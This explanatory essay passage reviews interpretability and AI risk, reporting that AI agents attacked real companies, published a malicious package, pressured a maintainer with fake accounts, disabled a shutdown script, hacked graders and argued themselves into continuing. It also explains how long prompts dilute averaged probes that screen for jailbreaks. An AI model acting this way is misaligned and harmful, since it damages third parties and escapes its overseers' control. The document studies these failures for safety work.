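Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing game, disputed what the DeepMind test shows. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so he saw the result as weaker evidence against autoencoders than against the idea that interpretability helps with this kind of task. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications, and that a large gap still suggests the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for a concept that people have already defined and labelled. He suggested testing whether autoencoder features predict what the model itself will do.

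### Probes in deployed systems

Probes are very cheap, since the model computes the activations anyway. By 2026 Google had deployed them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a difficult area, because a defender studying an old breach asks much the same questions as an attacker. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash in which the simplest design broke down on long prompts. That design scores each token and takes the average:

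$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe flags any prompt whose average token score is above 0, and that the ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each while every other token scores −1. A 20-token prompt containing the request averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the user hides the same request in 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the length of the prompt matters much less.

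| Detector | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, attacks disguised by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaged probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

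These rates depend on where the researchers set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all users are harmless. They write that every method missed at least 1% of the known jailbreaks, but one probe in their results missed only 0.8%. That probe also raised false alarms on 44% of long ordinary prompts.

The simple probe's 70% miss rate can be consistent with the near-perfect AUROC score in the 2025 test, which involved two unfamiliar jailbreaks and no very long prompts. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, but a deployed probe also needs a threshold that still works when the prompts change.

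Running the preferred probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each prompt. When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the doubtful 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars are wide.

Anthropic developed a similar design for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens both the user's request and the model's answer in every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing power, so the developers can make that stage very sensitive. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared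 with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier defence, and used a fortieth of the computing power needed for one large classifier to read everything. The probes also seemed to pick up signals that the separate classifier missed.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking this system, and none found a single strategy that drew answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That is encouraging, but an earlier version without probes had also withstood Anthropic's paid testing programme, and experts outside the programme broke that version with substantial effort and automated tools.

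Neither company can block all jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic still looks for jailbreaks by trying them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for this in October 2026 and compared the system with the bounties it had paid outsiders to attack its biological-weapons classifiers.

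The success of probes supports part of Amodei's case. A model's activations contain information about harmful intent, and developers who use it can stop more misuse at lower cost. But a probe does not explain the model. Marks argues that a probe used purely as a classifier should not count as interpretability, since nobody uses the direction it finds. Another participant in that discussion reported that directions from linear probes classified well but were no use for steering or removing the behaviour, so a probe may track something that merely accompanies the model's reasoning. Probes also need labelled examples, which developers can collect for cyberattacks but not for a fault they haven't thought of.

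A probe makes Gemini harder to misuse but leaves the model just as opaque. Opacity may help explain why developers cannot simply find and remove dangerous abilities, but they can reduce the risk without understanding the model much better. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, which covers both systems, points out that neither deals with models that learn during training to evade a probe. That problem is becoming practical, because OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for misaligned behaviour inside the company.

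### Can a terabyte of weights have a short explanation?

Three weeks after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that reverse-engineering was the wrong goal. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole is hard to derive from any of them. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the next.

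Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that advanced models are too large to be captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. A model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that any summary leaves out rare cases, where the danger often lies.

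Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Pictures of what activates individual neurons in image models turned out to be hard to interpret unless researchers picked the good ones. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's last example is sparse autoencoders. They conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

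The size argument is a strong objection to a complete explanation of a model, and therefore to Amodei's wish for an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of one. It is a much weaker objection to diagnosis. Whether a model took a particular scenario for a test is a yes-or-no question, and a correct one-word answer doesn't imply that anyone could shrink the model. Anthropic's 2027 target of detecting most model problems requires many such answers, but not a summary of the whole model.

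The point about rare cases applies to partial diagnosis too. A detector that works on typical examples can fail on unusual ones, as the averaged probe did on long prompts. But the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer has the same problem.

That approach is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It starts from patterns of activity across many neurons rather than the function of each neuron or circuit. Researchers look for the pattern that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say they and others have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove knowledge of some dangerous subjects. They argue that single components cannot matter much, since models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

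Probes fit this philosophy and their success supports it, but other results count against it. In *AuditBench*, the auditor succeeded less often when the model's activations were adjusted towards honesty than with ordinary chat. Some of the work that Hendrycks and Hiscott dismiss has also been useful for exploration, including the autoencoder feature that exposed the question marks, so it would be fairer to call its returns modest than nonexistent.

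### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The article's two versions differ on what DeepMind did in March 2025. In the newsletter version, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that DeepMind was lowering the priority of "its work on mechanistic interpretability". The version on the website of AI Frontiers, the article's publisher, correctly refers only to sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had paused basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool, and planned to study models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

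In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. Autoencoders still reconstructed activations with substantial errors that showed no sign of going away. Models also compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. In addition, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and awareness of being tested, and most existing techniques did not work well on it.

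Nanda, Engels and colleagues now recommend choosing a concrete task that stands in for a future safety problem, trying the simplest methods on it first, and judging success by results that don't depend on interpretability's own measures. They think they wasted much of 2024 measuring how well autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team looked for a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness. The best method needed only a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, researchers subtract the activations for one prompt from those for the other, and then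 push the model the opposite way while it works:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{test}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{real}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activations and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. With the awareness partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

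This is good evidence that partial understanding can help with misalignment, because the intervention exposed a problem that had not shown up in the ordinary tests. The 8% figure is less certain, because changing the activations can have side effects. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour really comes from reduced awareness of the test. The result also depends on which direction the researchers choose, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

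The team is willing to study models without looking inside them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, and the model always complied. Nanda, Engels and colleagues no longer believe that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

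One commenter on the post objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one. The steering example gives this some support, since DeepMind says it began when somebody at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards believing it was in real use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept research driven by curiosity, but they want researchers to set a time limit on it and then find a task that tests what they have learned. They still consider complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, and they kept using probes, steering and, for exploration, autoencoders.

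### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later Amodei's company made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

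Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than DeepMind's were. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If black-box methods are becoming less effective, developers need some way to read activations before anyone fully understands them. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have misbehaved in past incidents.

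Anthropic has kept some of its older programme. It continues basic research on how models think and generalise, though at several levels of detail. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June includes new work on sparse autoencoders and calls them a valuable tool. But the team has given up full decomposition as its main aim. The change strengthens Amodei's argument that opacity is dangerous, because Lindsey cites that danger as the reason to hurry. It also makes the 2027 target depend on partial methods, whose failures are hardest to foresee on unfamiliar cases.

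## False answers and unauthorised actions: was opacity the cause?

Circuit tracing may no longer be Anthropic's main aim, but it has explained fairly well why models give confident false answers, a common fault. Amodei listed such mistakes among the consequences of opacity. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about Dallas. In the same work, they examined how the model determines whether it has enough information to answer.

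### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it could not tell. They found that features for declining to answer are active by default when a user puts a question to the assistant, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. The model declined to answer about Batkin because nothing suppressed those default features. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model named a sport for him.

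The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known figure in AI, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the features for declining, so the model gave a plausible title. Weakening the known-answer features made the model more likely to apologise and decline.

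Opacity did not cause this error. Predicting text teaches a model to produce plausible continuations, and later training teaches it, imperfectly, when to decline. The same circuit would misfire even if everyone understood the model, but opacity helps explain why nobody could predict which questions would trigger the error.

Knowing the mechanism also does not yet give developers a fix. Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer to a question they had chosen, but did not measure how the same change would affect a model's answers in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions about familiar names, 900 correctly and 100 falsely. If weakening the features turned 80 of the false answers into refusals, but also a fifth of the correct ones, the developer would lose 180 correct answers to remove 80 false ones. Developers can also reward a model for admitting ignorance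 without knowing anything about the circuit, so a better record in newer models would not by itself show that interpretability had helped.

In Amodei's mortgage example, a lender that has to explain its refusals needs to give every rejected applicant the reason that actually drove the decision. Opacity is the obstacle here, as Amodei said, but circuit tracing as it stood in 2025 could not remove it. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of prompts, and a list of active features might not amount to a reason that an applicant could understand or contest. A lender can avoid the problem by scoring applicants with a simple formula that anyone can read. Amodei saw a commercial opening and wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability in industries where explanations for decisions are especially valuable.

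### The incidents of summer 2026

Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

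The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. All three incidents took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular had left the connection open.

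In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that. In another, an internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into neighbouring systems, but stopped when it recognised a real company. Claude Mythos 5 went further by registering an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and publishing a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database.

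In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the set-up blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. Unusual data transfers on 28 July led to the discovery, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 took such actions in nine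 of its 43 runs. In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had disabled some safety filters to see what the agents could do. Out-Law, a legal news service, lists both among five possible contributing factors, along with the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

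### Faults that Anthropic already knew about

On 30 July Anthropic judged that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had been working from a false statement about their environment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

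Anthropic had described both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's processes for users' credentials. Anthropic considers the 2026 incidents more severe than anything in those reports, but not a new kind of failure. It did not need to see inside Mythos 5 to learn that its models had these tendencies, or to understand the model in order to contain it. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

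The company can also partly explain where such behaviour comes from, and the explanation draws little on interpretability. Models train on many automatically scored tasks, called environments, and can score well on some of them by cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for repair. Some bad environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

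Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce reckless agents, but weaker evidence about Mythos 5. When Anthropic reviewed records of ordinary training runs, it found examples of biased reasoning, but their rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

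The evidence better supports Amodei's argument that opacity makes misbehaviour hard to predict. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This was partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. In a test of this kind that Anthropic has since built, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

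But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in this test they were right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The improvement may come from training, or from greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, the lower figure is weak evidence of how the models would act in the real world, which is hard to establish from their behaviour in tests.

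### Did Mythos 5 know that the internet was real?

The right remedy depends partly on what the models believed. If Mythos 5 mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer instructions might have been enough. If it worked out that the internet was real and found reasons to ignore this, the fault lies in its training. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as saying in August that it could not yet be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real.

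In July Anthropic took Mythos 5's written reasoning largely at face value. The model wrote that PyPI's defences seemed "like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be wrong, then decided one step later that everything was simulated. Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote.

Most of the evidence that changed its view came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read them that way only 1% of the time. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, but almost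 never by the time it published the package.

The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed itself, adding signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model wrote that the target might be real, but it went ahead just as often as before. It gave up on uploading the package to PyPI only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model in 90% of cases when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier. This suggests momentum accounts for some of the behaviour.

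The white-box evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Of 234 actions for which the written reasoning mentioned a simulation, 44 had autoencoder descriptions indicating that the environment was real, though the surrounding text contained no such statement.

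Descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions sometimes included the idea of "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers, or 4%, but suggests that the descriptions may only have summarised the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets and then carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison may mean little, because only 15 answers to the same question ended without the model carrying on, and at a rate of 10 in 210 one would expect fewer than one of them to show the signal.

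Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own. It says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. So far, interpretability has supported a diagnosis that rests mainly on other methods. Such investigations are now among the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, and better tools may help it learn more.

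Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A monitor that read activations might be harder to mislead, although the weak signals described above give little assurance of that. Monitors that watch for escapes and block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

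Black-box replays have limits of their own. The internal research model's decision to stop looked reassuring in July. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions brought the same independent chance of stopping, the chance that it would have stopped within *n* stretches is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = 1 - (1 - 0.055)^n$$

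After 200 actions, or 20 stretches, that comes to about 68%. But the true figure could be far lower if a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, and Anthropic does not know whether it does. Counting outcomes over ten actions cannot help to answer this, but knowing what makes the model stop would help.

### Risks that would remain in a transparent model

Some dangers would remain even if researchers could interpret models perfectly. One is the misuse of open-weight models, as Amodei concedes in a footnote. Understanding such a model might let a developer remove dangerous knowledge before release, but it gives the developer no control afterwards. Anyone with the weights can also adjust the model's activations, including to make it less careful.

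Economic disruption has little to do with opacity either. Amodei listed it alongside loss of control and misuse in September 2026. A model that employers understood and trusted could replace workers sooner than one they did not. The mortgage example implies this, since opacity keeps AI out of that work.

Amodei also says competitive haste can make all these risks more acute. Interpretability could slow companies down if it revealed something alarming, but only if they were prepared to act on it. In a small example of this problem, people at Anthropic had warnings about training environments but dismissed them and carried on.

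### What changed Amodei's mind about slowing down

In April 2025 Amodei compared slowing AI down against market pressure to trying "to stop a freight train with your toe". He thought "smoking gun" evidence might just make it possible, and that such evidence would most likely come from interpretability. In January 2026 he still wanted limited rules. *The Adolescence of Technology* supported much stronger action only if better evidence of imminent, concrete danger emerged, and it treated interpretability as one of several defences.

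By September he was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with his view in January that a slowdown was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue development. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

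His prediction about the source of the evidence therefore failed, at least in his own case. The swarm's behaviour alarmed him, and faster progress is not evidence of misalignment. Anthropic's white-box findings on its own incidents were much too tentative to serve as that evidence. He was more nearly right that strong evidence could shift the debate, though he conceded that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

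Companies may not slow down. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in September was to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Puel considered a modest step. The rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because current models had become capable enough to be worth studying. In April 2025, he had hoped to use part of a similar lead, gained through export controls, to let interpretability catch up.

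In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. This account blames opacity less than his April 2025 essay did, and it fits the incidents better, because Anthropic had seen biased reasoning and recklessness in its models before the summer and had released them anyway.
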